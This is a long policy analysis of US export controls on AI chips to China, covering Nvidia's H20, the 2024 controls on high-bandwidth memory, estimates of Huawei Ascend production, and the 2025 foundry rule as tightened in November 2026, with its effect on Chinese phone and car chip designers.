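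The crossover also depends on the model's design. In *Think Before You Grid-Search*, Yihua Liu (2026) analysed a model of V3's size on 16 H20s. When such a model serves many users at once, the chips must read nearly all of its experts from memory, but each token needs arithmetic from only a few. Liu estimates that arithmetic takes longer than reading the parameters only above roughly 225 simultaneous conversations of 8,000 tokens each. With 64 conversations, reading memory takes 19.7 milliseconds per step and arithmetic takes 3. These times are calculated minimums, not measurements of a running model, though Liu's tests of the chips reached 81% of the advertised memory bandwidth and 89% of the peak arithmetic speed.

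DeepSeek's compressed cache makes the H20 less competitive with the H100, as Somala points out. Chips have less data to read from memory, so speed in short and medium-length conversations depends more on arithmetic, where the H100 is far ahead. Liu's estimate already includes this effect.

The H20 is also slow at reading prompts, because this step, called prefill, is limited by arithmetic speed. Liu calculates that a prompt of about 8,000 tokens would take at least 256 milliseconds on 16 H20s and about 38 milliseconds on 16 H100s, if both run at half their peak speed. Someone chatting would hardly notice the difference. A coding assistant that reads 100,000 tokens before it starts would need more than three seconds instead of about half a second, and the chips would be busy throughout.

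### Who bought the H20, and for what

TechPowerUp's *NVIDIA Readying H20 AI GPU for Chinese Market* relayed a Reuters report that distributors were asking $12,000 to $15,000 for an H20, compared with roughly $16,900 for Huawei's Ascend 910B. Chinese internet companies had paid about $10,000 for an A800 in 2023. At about $12,300, an H20 cost 2.6 times as much as the A800 per unit of TPP but almost 40% less per unit of memory bandwidth, which made it poor value for training but good value for inference.

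The H20 sold well. Tom's Hardware's *Nvidia's defeatured H20 GPUs sell surprisingly well in China* cites an estimate by the analyst Claus Aasholm that sales were growing by 50% a quarter. According to Somala, SemiAnalysis estimated that Nvidia made more than a million H20s in 2024 and that most of them went to China. Nvidia (2025) reports selling another $4.6 billion worth in the quarter that ended on 27 April 2025, a tenth of its revenue. At $12,300 a chip, that would be about 370,000 H20s. Nvidia could not ship a further $2.5 billion worth that quarter because the US government imposed a licence requirement on 9 April.

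The biggest customers were the cloud groups. *The H20 Problem*, a paper from the Washington think tank Institute for Progress, estimated that about a million H20s were already in China in early 2025 and described pending orders from ByteDance, Alibaba and Tencent for 1.3 million more, worth over $16 billion. Somala writes that orders from companies such as ByteDance and Tencent jumped after DeepSeek released its models. DeepSeek had published the parameters of V3 and R1, so any company with suitable chips could offer the models to its own users. Liu writes that Ant Group, the payments company affiliated with Alibaba, helped deploy a DeepSeek model on 16 H20s, the same setup Liu analyzes.

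Some buyers probably trained on H20s as well. The Institute for Progress inferred from Tencent's own reports that the company may have used them to train its Hunyuan-Large model. This mattered legally because a separate rule requires a licence even for unlisted chips if the seller knows they will go into a Chinese supercomputer. The think tank calculated that about 2,700 H20s in one place would count as a supercomputer, and that the three companies would have needed around 500 separate data centres to stay below that level. Some of the chips would therefore very likely have ended up in clusters over the limit, but this does not prove what any particular buyer did.

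The rule limited the speed of each chip but not the number of chips a company could buy. A million H20s have the arithmetic speed of about 150,000 H100s and the memory bandwidth of about 1.2 million. Even 150,000 chips is over 70 times the size of the cluster that trained DeepSeek-V3.

### Why reasoning models made the H20 more valuable

When BIS wrote the rule, developers improved their models mainly through larger training runs. In September 2024 OpenAI released o1, a model that writes out a long chain of reasoning before it answers, and DeepSeek's R1 followed in January 2025. Such models can generate many times as much text per answer as earlier ones, and the H20 performs best at generating text.

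For example, suppose one user sends a 2,000-token prompt to the 70-billion-parameter model from before and gets a 500-token answer. If each chip reads the prompt at half its peak speed, the H20 takes about 1.9 seconds and the H100 takes 0.3. The H20 then writes the answer faster, so both finish after just under 11 seconds. If the answer is 10,000 tokens instead, the H20's slow start hardly matters, and it finishes in 177 seconds, compared with 209 for the H100.

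Reasoning models also generate a lot of text during training, because reinforcement learning has them write trial answers. Writing those answers depends heavily on memory bandwidth, while updating the model's parameters afterwards depends on arithmetic speed. A company with both H20s and older H800s can use the H20s to write the answers and the H800s to update the parameters. *AReaL-Hex* (2025) describes reinforcement learning tests on a mixed cluster of up to 56 H20s and H800s. The connection between the two groups of chips carried only 1.5 gigabytes a second, far less than the links inside a server.

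Developers also use existing models to write training material for new ones. Somala also points to software agents, which work through long tasks in many steps, and AI systems that help with research. These uses made it harder to justify controls that treated inference as secondary.

### The dispute over a memory bandwidth limit

The Institute for Progress proposed two ways to close the gap. BIS could make memory bandwidth a third measure alongside TPP and performance density, with an adjustable threshold. Or it could restrict every data centre chip packaged with a type of HBM that already needs a licence when sold separately. The second option would reuse existing definitions but be harder to fine-tune. The think tank also argued that Nvidia could not make enough chips to meet demand, so making H20s took production capacity away from chips for American buyers.

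Somala wanted BIS to restrict the H20 quickly because inference chips stay useful longer than training chips. An older chip might deliver 60 to 70% of a new one's inference performance, so every H20 sold before a ban would remain useful for years. This is a good reason to act early, but it also means a late ban would achieve less, since China already had around a million H20s and large stocks of A100s, A800s and H800s.

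Another of Somala's arguments is weaker. He calculates that China could do twice as much inference as the United States with one fifteenth of the hardware if it ran its models 30 times as efficiently. That efficiency gap would require American companies to ignore methods that DeepSeek had published.

Nvidia opposed restrictions on the H20. Its finance chief, Colette Kress, points out in CRN Asia's *Nvidia CEO Jensen Huang decries US export curbs* that the company had sold the chip with the previous administration's approval. Nvidia also had a great deal to lose because the H20 had no market outside China, as the company told investors on its *NVDA Q1 2026 Earnings Call*.

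Aaron Ginn, co-founder of the computing company Hydra Host, made a broader case in a Wall Street Journal article that Nvidia shared. According to Notebookcheck's *Nvidia amplifies op-ed claiming H20 export ban failed*, Ginn argued that the halt in H20 sales from April to July 2025 had not slowed Chinese AI and had reduced US influence. He pointed to new models from companies such as Z.ai and to banned Nvidia chips reaching China through the grey market. He was criticising the H20 ban, but a bandwidth limit strict enough to cover the chip would have had the same effect. Three months is too short to test either policy, because the companies still had the H20s they had already bought, and Somala expects export controls to take one to two years to show their full effect.

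*Nvidia in Chinese Market*, from the Brussels think tank ECIPE, expresses doubt that hardware limits can hold back a country whose engineers keep finding more efficient methods. But it acknowledges that the H20's memory was ideal for running models like DeepSeek's, which is the main reason supporters of export controls give for restricting the chip.

A bandwidth limit would have a technical weakness as well. Inference is easier than training to divide among chips, and the chips' memory bandwidth adds up. Five L20s together can read slightly more data per second than one H20. The L20s lack the H20's fast links, so they would lose some of that speed in practice, but the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) would still need something like the density test to stop companies from combining smaller chips. In January 2026, BIS added memory bandwidth to its rules as one condition for case-by-case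 review of exports to China. It set the ceiling at 6,500 gigabytes a second, more than one and a half times the H20's bandwidth.

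## December 2024: controls on memory, and the turn to Chinese-made chips

The 2023 rule put no limit on memory, which is why the H20 was good at inference. On 2 December 2024 BIS restricted high-bandwidth memory (HBM), but only when a company sells it separately from a processor. Nvidia could still send H20s to China with HBM inside, while Samsung now needed a licence to sell the same kind of memory to Huawei. The rule therefore hurt Chinese companies that design AI chips, but not those that buy American chips.

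### How the rule defines HBM

The new entry, 3A090.c, covers memory that delivers more than 2 gigabytes a second for each square millimetre it occupies:

memory bandwidth density = bandwidth of the stack or package ÷ its area

An HBM3 stack delivers 819 gigabytes a second from roughly 120 square millimetres, so its bandwidth density is nearly 7 gigabytes a second per square millimetre. A phone memory module that delivers 51 gigabytes a second would have to fit into about 26 square millimetres to reach the threshold, and real modules are several times that size. According to the Bureau of Industry and Security's rule text (2024), every HBM stack then in production exceeded the threshold. BIS measured density because a limit on bandwidth alone would have let designers avoid it by using more, smaller stacks at little extra cost.

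Samsung and SK Hynix, which make most of the world's high-bandwidth memory (HBM), are Korean, but the foreign direct product rule covers their products too. The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) presumes it will deny a license if the buyer is Chinese and approve one if the buyer is a foreign-owned company in China. A narrow exception, *License Exception High Bandwidth Memory (HBM)*, covers slower stacks, with a bandwidth density below 3.3 GB/s per square millimeter. It requires that the chip designer buy the memory directly, that the seller ship it straight to the packaging site, and that the finished chip normally stay below the limits for AI chips.

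BIS exempted HBM already packaged with a processor, reasoning that the limits on total processing performance (TPP) and performance density cover the finished chip. A Chinese company could therefore legally get fast new memory only as part of an American chip below those limits, such as the H20.

### The month before the deadline

The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Foreign-Produced Direct Product Rule Additions* (2024) took effect at once but gave sellers of HBM until 31 December to comply. Patel, Kourabi and colleagues (2025) estimate in *Huawei Ascend Production Ramp* that Samsung shipped 7 million stacks to China that month, and that China acquired about 13 million in total.

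Huawei's main AI chip in 2025, the Ascend 910C, has 128 gigabytes of HBM, in eight stacks of 16 gigabytes each. The whole stockpile was therefore enough for about 1.6 million chips. The stacks from the last month alone were enough for about 875,000, more than all the Ascend chips Huawei made in 2025. The four-week grace period may thus have delayed the rule's effect by about a year, although Chinese companies had also had months of warning from press reports.

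Patel and colleagues expected the stockpile to run out by the end of 2025. Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI hardware, expects it to last into 2026, partly because Huawei also got smuggled HBM. Epoch bases its smuggling estimate, which it calls highly speculative, on unusual jumps in revenue at two Samsung distributors. Patel and colleagues allege that the same distributors had supplied HBM attached to chips that did not work. If so, the distributors used the exemption for packaged chips to sell memory.

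### What Huawei needs to make an Ascend

HBM is only one of the things a Chinese chip designer needs, and the US controls affect each of them differently.

| Step | Who does it for Chinese designers | US control |
|---|---|---|
| Design | The designers themselves, often with American software | Design files can fall under US law |
| Processor manufacture | Formerly TSMC, now mainly SMIC | TSMC needs a licence, and SMIC cannot buy the best tools |
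| Memory | Formerly Samsung and SK Hynix, increasingly CXMT | The HBM rule and limits on tools for making HBM |
| Packaging | Chinese firms such as JCET and Tongfu | Few direct limits |
| Software | Huawei's own system, CANN | No direct limit |

According to Patel and colleagues, Huawei obtained more than 2.9 million Ascend dies from TSMC in violation of the foundry restrictions, and these supplied much of its production in 2024 and 2025. BIS tightened the foundry rules for Chinese designers in January 2025. SMIC lacks the most advanced lithography machines, which print a chip's circuits. Epoch AI puts SMIC's best process in mass production at 113 million transistors per square millimetre, half the density of the TSMC process that Nvidia uses for its newest chips.

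Large dies are also hard to make on such a process because each one is more likely to contain a defect. Epoch AI gives the example of a process on which 70% of 137-square-millimetre phone chips work. At the same defect rate, about 18% of the 910C's 665-square-millimetre dies would work, compared with 35% of the 400-square-millimetre dies in its successor, the Ascend 950. More of the smaller dies also fit on a wafer, so Huawei would get over three times as many working dies from each wafer.

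Even so, SMIC's capacity is probably not the tightest limit. Patel and colleagues estimated that SMIC could process 45,000 advanced wafers a month by the end of 2025, rising to 60,000 in 2026 and 80,000 in 2027. At the yields above and two dies per chip, 10,000 wafers a month would be enough for about 850,000 910Cs or 3 million 950s a year. But SMIC also uses its advanced capacity to make phone chips and chips for Huawei's rivals, such as Cambricon.

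Memory is scarcer. To make HBM, a factory etches tiny vertical channels through each memory die and fills them with metal so the stacked dies can exchange data. The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) restricted the tools that etch these channels when it restricted HBM. They were among 24 new types of controlled tools in the package, according to BIS slides. But Epoch AI notes that the controls cover etching tools from the American company Lam Research but not from Japan's Tokyo Electron. CXMT, China's largest memory maker, had also bought years' worth of equipment in advance.

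CXMT still has trouble making HBM. *CXMT to start AI memory production* (Popa, 2026) relays a Reuters report from late October that only 20 to 30% of the company's HBM3E chips are usable, compared with about 70% at SK Hynix. Reuters' sources expected limited production to begin within two months, and one said the chips performed more like the older HBM3. A month later, *China's memory giants have a record year as Huawei ships HBM* (Downing, 2026) reported that no Chinese company was making HBM in volume yet.

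### How many chips China makes

Epoch AI estimates that Huawei made 800,000 Ascend chips in 2025 and will make about 1.5 million in 2026. Patel and colleagues' figure for 2025 is almost the same, 805,000. To get its 2026 estimate, Epoch AI worked out how many chips each source of memory could support:

| Chip | Units in 2026 | Likely source of memory |
|---|---|---|
| Ascend 950PR | 750,000 | Slower memory that is not HBM, possibly from CXMT |
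| Ascend 910C | 430,000 | Old Samsung stock, stretched by smuggled HBM |
| Ascend 950DT | 240,000 | HBM from CXMT and a smaller Chinese company, XMC |
| Ascend 950DT | 80,000 | Smuggled HBM |

These chips have the combined arithmetic speed of about 880,000 H100s. Nvidia's worldwide output for 2026 equals about 23 million H100s, so Huawei's is just under 4% as large, or up to 6% within Epoch AI's range. If an older 910B counts as half a 910C, Huawei's 2025 output equalled roughly 580,000 H100s. The number of chips nearly doubles in 2026, but their combined speed rises by only about half, because a 950 has a lower TPP than a 910C.

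However, a comparison with Nvidia's worldwide sales is a poor way to judge what Chinese companies can use. Huawei's output for 2026 alone has nearly six times the total arithmetic speed of the million or so H20s that were in China in early 2025, and about the same total memory bandwidth.

Sales figures provide a partial check on Epoch AI's estimate. 凤凰网's *英伟达中国数据中心AI芯片市场份额降至34% 出货量同比降44%* (2026) reports data from the market research firm IDC showing that Huawei shipped 572,000 AI chips in China in the first half of 2026, up from just over 300,000 a year earlier, while Nvidia shipped 678,000, down 44%. Huawei would have to ship about 930,000 in the second half to reach 1.5 million for the year, so the estimate may be somewhat high.

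The IDC figures also show that an influential forecast was too low. In September 2025, Patel and colleagues wrote that CXMT would make enough HBM for only 250,000 to 300,000 910Cs in 2026, and that Huawei could not make even a million chips without more foreign HBM. Huawei shipped about twice the lower forecast in six months. It still had some foreign memory, and it had designed the 950PR to work with slower memory, which Patel and colleagues had considered unsuitable for leading models.

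Other Chinese designers are much smaller. IDC puts T-Head, Alibaba's chip unit, at 7% of the market, Cambricon at 5%, Baidu's Kunlunxin at 4% and Hygon at 3%. The whole market was about 2 million chips, so T-Head shipped roughly 140,000 in six months and Cambricon 100,000. Cambricon's goal of 500,000 chips in 2026, reported in Tom's Hardware's *Cambricon targets 500,000 AI chips in 2026*, now looks out of reach. JP Morgan estimated 300,000 to 350,000, according to 3DTested's *China's chip champions ramp up production of AI accelerators at domestic fabs*. The bank counted chips when SMIC starts making them, about eight months before they are finished, so many will reach customers only in 2027.

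### Ascend and Nvidia chips compared

The table repeats the H20 calculations for the newer chips. For a 70-billion-parameter model stored at 8 bits, it shows how long each chip would take to read a 2,000-token prompt at half its peak speed, and then to write each token.

| Chip | TPP | Memory bandwidth (TB/s) | Reading the prompt (seconds) | Writing a token (milliseconds) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ascend 910C | 12,800 | 3.2 | 0.7 | 22 |
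| Ascend 950PR | 8,000 | 1.6 | 0.6 | 44 |
| Ascend 950DT | 8,000 | 4.0 | 0.6 | 17.5 |
| Nvidia H20 | 2,370 | 4.0 | 1.9 | 17.5 |
| Nvidia H100 | 15,800 | 3.35 | 0.3 | 21 |
| Nvidia B300 | 54,000 | 8.0 | 0.1 | 9 |

The two versions of the 950 have the same processor. Huawei sells the PR for reading prompts, where slow memory does little harm, and saves its scarce HBM for the DT, which is meant for writing answers. The PR reads a prompt more than three times as fast as the H20 but takes two and a half times as long to write each token. The H20 has slow arithmetic, which BIS limited for American chips, while the PR has slow memory, which BIS limited for Chinese ones.

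The Council on Foreign Relations' *China's AI Chip Deficit* points out that Huawei's 2026 chip, the 950, is weaker than its predecessor, the 910C, and its TPP is more than a third lower. But the 950 may be the better chip for companies that train the way DeepSeek does, because the 910C has no native support for the 8-bit floating-point arithmetic that DeepSeek used to train V3. The 950 performs about 1,000 trillion operations a second in that format, half as many as an H100, while the 910C performs 800 trillion at 16 bits.

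Ascend chips may also fall short of their specifications. Shan and Patel (2026), in *The Huawei-DeepSeek Symbiosis*, found many variants of the Ascend 950 with different numbers of working cores and amounts of memory. They think that too few of the dies and memory stacks meet the full specification, and that Huawei pairs weaker processors with weaker memory to avoid wasting either.

Huawei's chips are also expensive. China Economic Review's *Chinese chipmakers raise prices as memory shortage hits* (2026) reports that Huawei was quoting over 250,000 yuan, or about $37,000, for a 950DT by September. At that price, the 950DT offers only about half as much memory bandwidth per dollar as a $40,000 B300. The two chips would offer the same bandwidth per dollar at the prices Epoch AI assumed, which were $20,000 for a 950DT and $40,000 for a B300.

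### Linking many weaker chips

Eric Xu, one of Huawei's chairmen, has conceded that a single Ascend chip cannot match Nvidia's best chip, according to IEEE ComSoc. Huawei tries to make up for this by connecting more chips. Its CloudMatrix 384 links 384 Ascend 910Cs, while Nvidia's comparable system, the NVL72, links 72 Blackwell chips. Huawei's system has almost twice the arithmetic speed and slightly more than twice the memory bandwidth of an NVL72 with B200s.

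The CloudMatrix 384's main disadvantage is that it uses much more electricity. SemiAnalysis estimated in 2025 that it draws about 560 kilowatts, compared with about 145 for an NVL72, which is nearly four times the power for twice the arithmetic. It also fills 16 racks instead of one and has many more parts that can fail.

Huawei's next system, the Atlas 950 SuperPoD, links up to 8,192 chips, which together do arithmetic as fast as about 4,100 H100s, twice the number of chips in the cluster that trained V3. In the CloudMatrix, every chip can exchange data with any other at full speed, but Huawei could not do this with thousands of chips. The SuperPoD instead groups 64 chips into a rack, 16 racks into a pod and eight pods into the full system, so data for a distant chip has to pass through shared links that may be congested.

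This matters less for inference, where the messages between chips are small, than for training, where programmers have to keep most of the traffic between neighbouring chips. Inference also benefits from a large system, because spreading a model's experts over more chips means each chip reads less from memory. Epoch AI considers large systems Huawei's strongest area, but Huawei has not published figures showing how fast data can cross the whole network.

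### Running models on Chinese chips

Inference was easier than training to move to Chinese chips. The 910C has nearly the memory bandwidth of an H100, and a fault during inference interrupts some answers rather than a training run that may have lasted weeks. Huawei and its partners were already serving DeepSeek's R1 on a CloudMatrix 384 in 2025.

Although Chinese chips can run DeepSeek's models, Patel and colleagues wrote in September 2025 that Western hardware still produced most of DeepSeek's output. Software was one obstacle to using Chinese chips more. Huawei's CANN is less mature and harder to use than Nvidia's CUDA, which leading AI companies have spent years improving.

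In 2026 DeepSeek did much of this software work itself. According to Shan and Patel, it released Ascend versions of several of its main programming tools on 30 September, including those for matrix arithmetic and for sending data to experts. TechNode's *DeepSeek opens production inference code for Huawei Ascend chips* (2026) reports that DeepSeek then published the code it uses to run its V4.1 Flash model for customers on Ascends. This is better evidence than a demonstration, because DeepSeek relies on that code for its own service. Other companies can also use the code to run the same model without solving the same problems themselves.

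### Training on Chinese chips

Training has gone less well. Epoch AI writes that Huawei sent engineers to help DeepSeek train its R2 model on Ascends, but they could not complete a single training run. DeepSeek went back to Nvidia chips. Patel and colleagues also say that using Huawei chips delayed DeepSeek's next model.

Training on Chinese chips had some limited successes in 2026. *Huawei-led team claims it post-trained DeepSeek's 1.6-trillion-parameter model* (James, 2026) describes a Shenzhen government announcement that the team used a cluster of 1,000 910Cs. Post-training adjusts a finished model with much less data than pre-training, which normally takes most of the computing power. The team adjusted all of the model's parameters, which is harder than changing a small part of them. But DeepSeek had already done the pre-training, and the team that did the post-training was not DeepSeek's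 own. *Huawei chips refine DeepSeek model in leap for China’s AI self-reliance* (Feng, 2026) still described Chinese chipmakers as struggling with training.

Some developers say they have trained whole models on Ascends. Huawei reported in 2025 that it had trained Pangu Ultra MoE, a 718-billion-parameter model, on about 6,000 of its chips and reached 30% of their peak speed. DeepSeek had reached about 39 to 44% with V3 on H800s. Z.ai said in January 2026 that it had trained GLM-Image, an image generator, entirely on Ascends, which is a much smaller job than training a leading language model. These are the companies' own accounts, but Huawei's at least shows that its chips can complete a long training run when Huawei writes the software itself.

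Chinese chips may not yet be used to train the largest models. In September 2026, 快科技's *DeepSeek V4.1 Pro或为2万亿参数* (2026) listed Chinese models with more than 2 trillion parameters, including Moonshot's Kimi K3 and Alibaba's Qwen 3.8 Max, and noted that none of their developers had advertised training on Chinese chips. A company that had done this would have good reason to advertise it. Li's *China's AI chip share tops 50%, but Nvidia still rules frontier training* (2026) likewise found Nvidia ahead in training the most advanced models, even after Chinese designers had taken more than half of the market.

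DeepSeek may be the next to try training on Chinese-made chips. It reportedly plans to train its V5 model on Huawei's Ascend chips, according to a report in the Chinese newspaper STAR Market Daily that cited industry sources (TechNode, *DeepSeek reportedly plans to train V5 model on Huawei Ascend chips*, 2026). *DeepSeek V5 reportedly targets Huawei Ascend 950 training in 2027* (Li, 2026) describes the plan as a possible extension of DeepSeek's partnership with Huawei from inference to full training. That suggests that DeepSeek used Ascends mainly to run its V4 models, not to pre-train them.

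### Do the controls help Chinese chipmakers?

Jensen Huang, Nvidia's chief executive, has repeatedly said that US export controls force his company to give up a $50 billion market to Huawei. Sales figures support part of this argument. Tom's Hardware's *Huawei braces for $12 billion in AI chip revenue* reports that Huawei expected its AI chip revenue to grow from $7.5 billion in 2025 to about $12 billion in 2026, based on orders from customers such as Alibaba, ByteDance and Tencent, which had been among the biggest buyers of Nvidia's H20. The US rules do not explain the whole shift, because Beijing also issued guidance against buying Nvidia chips.

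But orders help Huawei only if it can fill them. In September 2026 it was quoting prices for the 950DT 20 to 50% higher than two months earlier, and Cambricon had raised the price of its next chip by 20 to 30%. Some of the increase is explained by HBM becoming more expensive worldwide. But according to Reuters' sources, Chinese chip designers also could not get enough HBM to raise production, and it could cost several times the normal price on unofficial channels. If Huawei cannot raise production, new orders will mostly lengthen its waiting list.

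Patel and colleagues estimated that with enough HBM, Huawei could have made over 5 million 910Cs in 2026. That probably overstates the HBM rule's effect on Huawei, since they were too pessimistic about what it could do without the memory, and they favour strict controls. China's requests in trade talks in 2025 may be a better sign of which restriction hurts most. According to the same article, Chinese negotiators wanted looser limits on HBM, not access to TSMC or lithography machines.

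Limits on Nvidia's sales therefore bring Huawei customers, but limits on memory and tools reduce what it can sell them. Huang's argument would be much stronger if BIS had restricted only Nvidia's chips and let Samsung keep supplying HBM.

Over time, higher demand could also improve production. Epoch AI describes how this could work for software, with developers who cannot get Nvidia chips running their models on Ascends, finding the faults and helping Huawei fix them. DeepSeek's releases in September and December 2026 are an example. Shan and Patel expect DeepSeek to rely mainly on Huawei's hardware and software by 2028, or even 2027. The shortage has a similar effect on memory. CXMT is preparing to sell HBM even though most of its output is unusable, which would make little sense if its customers could buy from SK Hynix.

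However, memory production will take years to catch up. Epoch AI estimates that if Huawei used only Chinese HBM, its output in 2028 would equal just under a million H100s, about 1% of Nvidia's. In an optimistic scenario for 2030, China would have 18 times as much wafer capacity for HBM as at the end of 2026, and Huawei's output would equal 12 to 18 million H100s, which is less than Nvidia is making in 2026.

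## January 2025: controls on chip factories, and the effect on phones, cars and robots

TSMC had made millions of Ascend dies that ended up with Huawei, even though the controls already prohibited this. In January 2025 BIS responded with a rule that stopped foundries from simply trusting what a customer told them about a chip. The rule also became the main US control on Chinese makers of phones, cars and robots, because the limits on chip performance hardly affect these companies. At first most Chinese phone chips could pass the rule's tests. In November 2026 BIS stopped letting Chinese designers use those tests, and TSMC reportedly suspended some of their orders.

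### Device chips and the performance limits

The 2023 rule does not control chips with a TPP below 4,800 if their makers neither design nor market them for data centres. The table compares four device chips against that limit, using their makers' published speeds for 8-bit numbers, in trillions of operations a second.

| Chip | Use | Advertised speed | Speed without sparsity | TPP | Share of the limit |
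|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Xiaomi XRING O1 | Phones | 44 | 44 | 352 | 7% |
| Nvidia Jetson Orin NX | Small robots | 100 | 50 | 400 | 8% |
| Nvidia Drive Orin | Cars | 254 | 127 | 1,016 | 21% |
| Nvidia Jetson Thor | Humanoid robots | 1,035 | 517.5 | 4,140 | 86% |

Xiaomi does not say whether its figure assumes sparsity, so the table may overstate the O1's speed. The figure also covers only the part of the chip built for AI. The O1's graphics processor would add perhaps 200 to the TPP, but the total would still be about a ninth of the limit.

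Thor, which Nvidia also sells in a similar version for cars, is much closer to the limit. It stays under only because BIS counts speed without sparsity. Nvidia's advertised figure, which includes sparsity, would give it a TPP of 8,280. Thor also benefits from the exemption for chips that are not meant for data centres. If Nvidia marketed it for data centres, exports would require a licence or at least advance notice to BIS, unless the chip's silicon covered about 2,600 square millimetres, more than three times the area of the H100's processor.

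A successor only 16% faster than Thor would reach the 4,800 limit, and Nvidia would have to notify BIS before selling it in China. A large carmaker could cope with that, but a robot start-up that buys a few hundred modules from a distributor would find it harder, because the procedure excludes distributors. The limit applies to each chip separately, so a carmaker can put two Thors in one car without exceeding it.

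For now, a Chinese company can put Nvidia's chips in its cars and robots without a licence. The rules are different for a company that designs its own chip and needs a foreign foundry to make it.

### A chip is restricted until someone vouches for it

The foundry rule took effect on 16 January 2025, and companies had to comply from 31 January. BIS says in the Federal Register that companies had asked for clearer guidance on how to check a chip's performance, and that it wanted to give foundries "objective, bright-line rules".

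The rule covers logic chips, which process data rather than store it, if a foundry makes them on a process of 16 or 14 nanometres or below, or with non-planar transistors. The nanometre figures are labels for generations of manufacturing technology, and smaller numbers mean newer ones. When a foundry or a packaging company wants to ship such a chip, it must presume that the chip is fast enough for the upper tier of entry 3A090 and is meant for data centres. The second presumption takes away the exemption for other uses, such as phones. If the foundry cannot overcome the presumption, it must get a licence for a phone processor wherever an H100 would need one.

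The Federal Register text gives three ways to overcome the presumption:

| Who vouches for the chip | What they must confirm |
|---|---|
| An approved or authorised designer | TPP and performance density are below the limits |
| The foundry, if it packages the chip outside China and Macau | The transistor count is below the limit |
| An approved packaging company | The transistor count is below the limit |

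BIS keeps a list of approved designers. The list includes Nvidia, AMD, Apple and MediaTek but no company from mainland China, according to *TSMC tightens China AI chip curbs* (2026), a Reuters report in The Straits Times. A designer that was not on the list could also be "authorised" if it was headquartered in Taiwan or certain countries friendly to the United States and agreed to give the foundry information to pass on to BIS. Since 13 April 2026, such a designer has also had to apply for approved status, and its authorisation ends 180 days after it applies. Companies located in China or with an ultimate parent there could not be authorised.

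Chinese designers therefore depended on the transistor count. The standard limit is 30 billion transistors for the whole finished package, so a designer cannot get around it by combining several smaller dies. For chips without HBM, the limit was due to rise to 35 billion for shipments in 2027 and 40 billion from 2029.

The foundry can estimate a chip's transistor count by multiplying the area of the die by the highest number of transistors its process can fit into a square millimetre. If the result is too high, it can count the transistors in the design file instead. By common estimates, TSMC's 3-nanometre process fits about 216 million transistors into a square millimetre, so a die reaches 30 billion at about 139 square millimetres. The 7-nanometre process fits about 91 million, so a die reaches 30 billion at about 330 square millimetres, and the 16-nanometre process fits about 29 million,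 which raises the area to about 1,030 square millimetres. Lithography machines cannot print a single die much larger than 850 square millimetres, so any 16-nanometre chip with one die was certain to pass.

Transistor count is only a rough guide to AI performance. A data centre chip with the A100's design but just under 30 billion transistors, instead of 54 billion, would have a TPP of about 2,760 and a performance density of about 6.0. It would therefore need a licence under the performance limits, even though its transistor count would be below the limit. A foundry that knew the chip's real performance would still have needed a licence, but the count was meant to help foundries that could not be sure.

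### How the November 2026 rule narrowed the tests

*Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors* (Bureau of Industry and Security, 2026) is mainly about who may rent computing power, but it also changed the foundry rule. The bureau wanted to oversee companies from certain countries that hire manufacturers in other countries to make their advanced chips.

A Korean trade newspaper article, *美, 동남아 우회 AI칩 '패스트트랙' 닫았다…韓 파운드리·후공정 악영향 우려* (이, 2026), describes the change most clearly. Foundries and packagers can no longer use the transistor count to overcome the presumption for a designer that is located in China, Russia or another country of concern, or whose ultimate parent has its headquarters there. The same applies to designers from Singapore, Malaysia, Indonesia, Thailand and Brazil. The only way left is for the designer to be approved or authorised. Otherwise, the foundry needs a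 licence.

Because the rule depends on a company's ultimate parent, a Chinese phone maker gains nothing by ordering through a subsidiary in California. According to 이, the rule covers the five additional countries because Chinese investors might set up front companies in Southeast Asia and split AI chips into pieces below the limit. But the rule does not exempt a designer in Singapore with no Chinese owners. That may be one reason TSMC also paused shipments to some non-Chinese designers. Faisal (2026), in *TSMC and Samsung Pause Chip Shipments to China*, attributes the report of that pause to Nikkei Asia.

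Under the change, a count by the foundry or packager no longer helps a Chinese designer. Some press reports describe this loosely. Faisal writes that BIS scrapped an exemption for chips designed for non-AI uses, but under the January 2025 text it was never enough for a customer to tell the foundry that a chip was for phones. Morales (2026), in *TSMC reportedly pauses shipments to Chinese designers*, says that foundries can no longer rely on their customers' specifications, but the 2025 rule already ruled that out for designers that were neither approved nor authorised.

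BIS released the text on 16 November and it took effect on 19 November, which gave companies almost no time to prepare. According to Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026), a law firm's summary, a 30-day grace period covers only certain shipments that were already on their way. Chinese chip designers therefore didn't get the chance to stock up that they had with HBM in December 2024. BIS is accepting comments until 19 January 2027 and could still change the rule.

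The change makes sense for AI chips, because the transistor count could miss a controlled one, but it puts a heavy burden on phone chips. A foundry can measure a 109-square-millimetre phone chip and find it far too small to compete with an H100, but since November the measurement has made no legal difference if the designer is Chinese. BIS could have lowered the limit for Chinese designers to, say, 20 billion transistors, which would have blocked more AI chips and still let some phone chips through. But that would also have allowed smaller AI chips, which a company could use in larger numbers.

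### Xiaomi, Horizon, Nio and Xpeng

Four Chinese companies show how differently the rule can affect device makers. The speeds and transistor counts in the table come from the companies' announcements. The foundries and processes for Horizon and Nio come from press reports and are less certain. The lower TPP figure applies if the advertised speed assumes sparsity, and the higher one if it does not.

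| Chip | Use | Foundry and process | Transistors | Advertised speed | TPP |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Xiaomi XRING O1 | Phones | TSMC, 3 nm | 19 billion | 44 | up to about 550 |
| Horizon Journey 6P | Cars | TSMC, 7 nm | 37 billion | 560 | 2,240 to 4,480 |
| Nio Shenji NX9031 | Cars | TSMC, 5 nm | over 50 billion | over 1,000 | 4,000 to 8,000 |
| Xpeng Turing | Cars and robots | Unconfirmed | Unconfirmed | about 750 | 3,000 to 6,000 |

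Xiaomi's O1 is the clearest case. It would have been under the transistor limit even by the cruder method, which estimates about 23.5 billion transistors from its area of 109 square millimetres, but TSMC has needed a licence to ship it since 19 November. すまほん!!'s *中国メーカー独自SoC「玄戒O3」に危機？* (2026), from a Japanese phone news site, discusses whether the licence requirement also puts a newer Xiaomi chip, the XRING O3, at risk.

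Xiaomi could keep selling phones without its own processor, since most of its models use processors from Qualcomm or MediaTek, both approved designers. The rule depends on who designed the chip, so a Xiaomi phone with a MediaTek processor is unaffected even if that processor is faster than Xiaomi's own. But Xiaomi could lose its investment in chip design and its chance to rely less on American and Taiwanese suppliers. Oppo and Vivo can also buy from MediaTek and Qualcomm.

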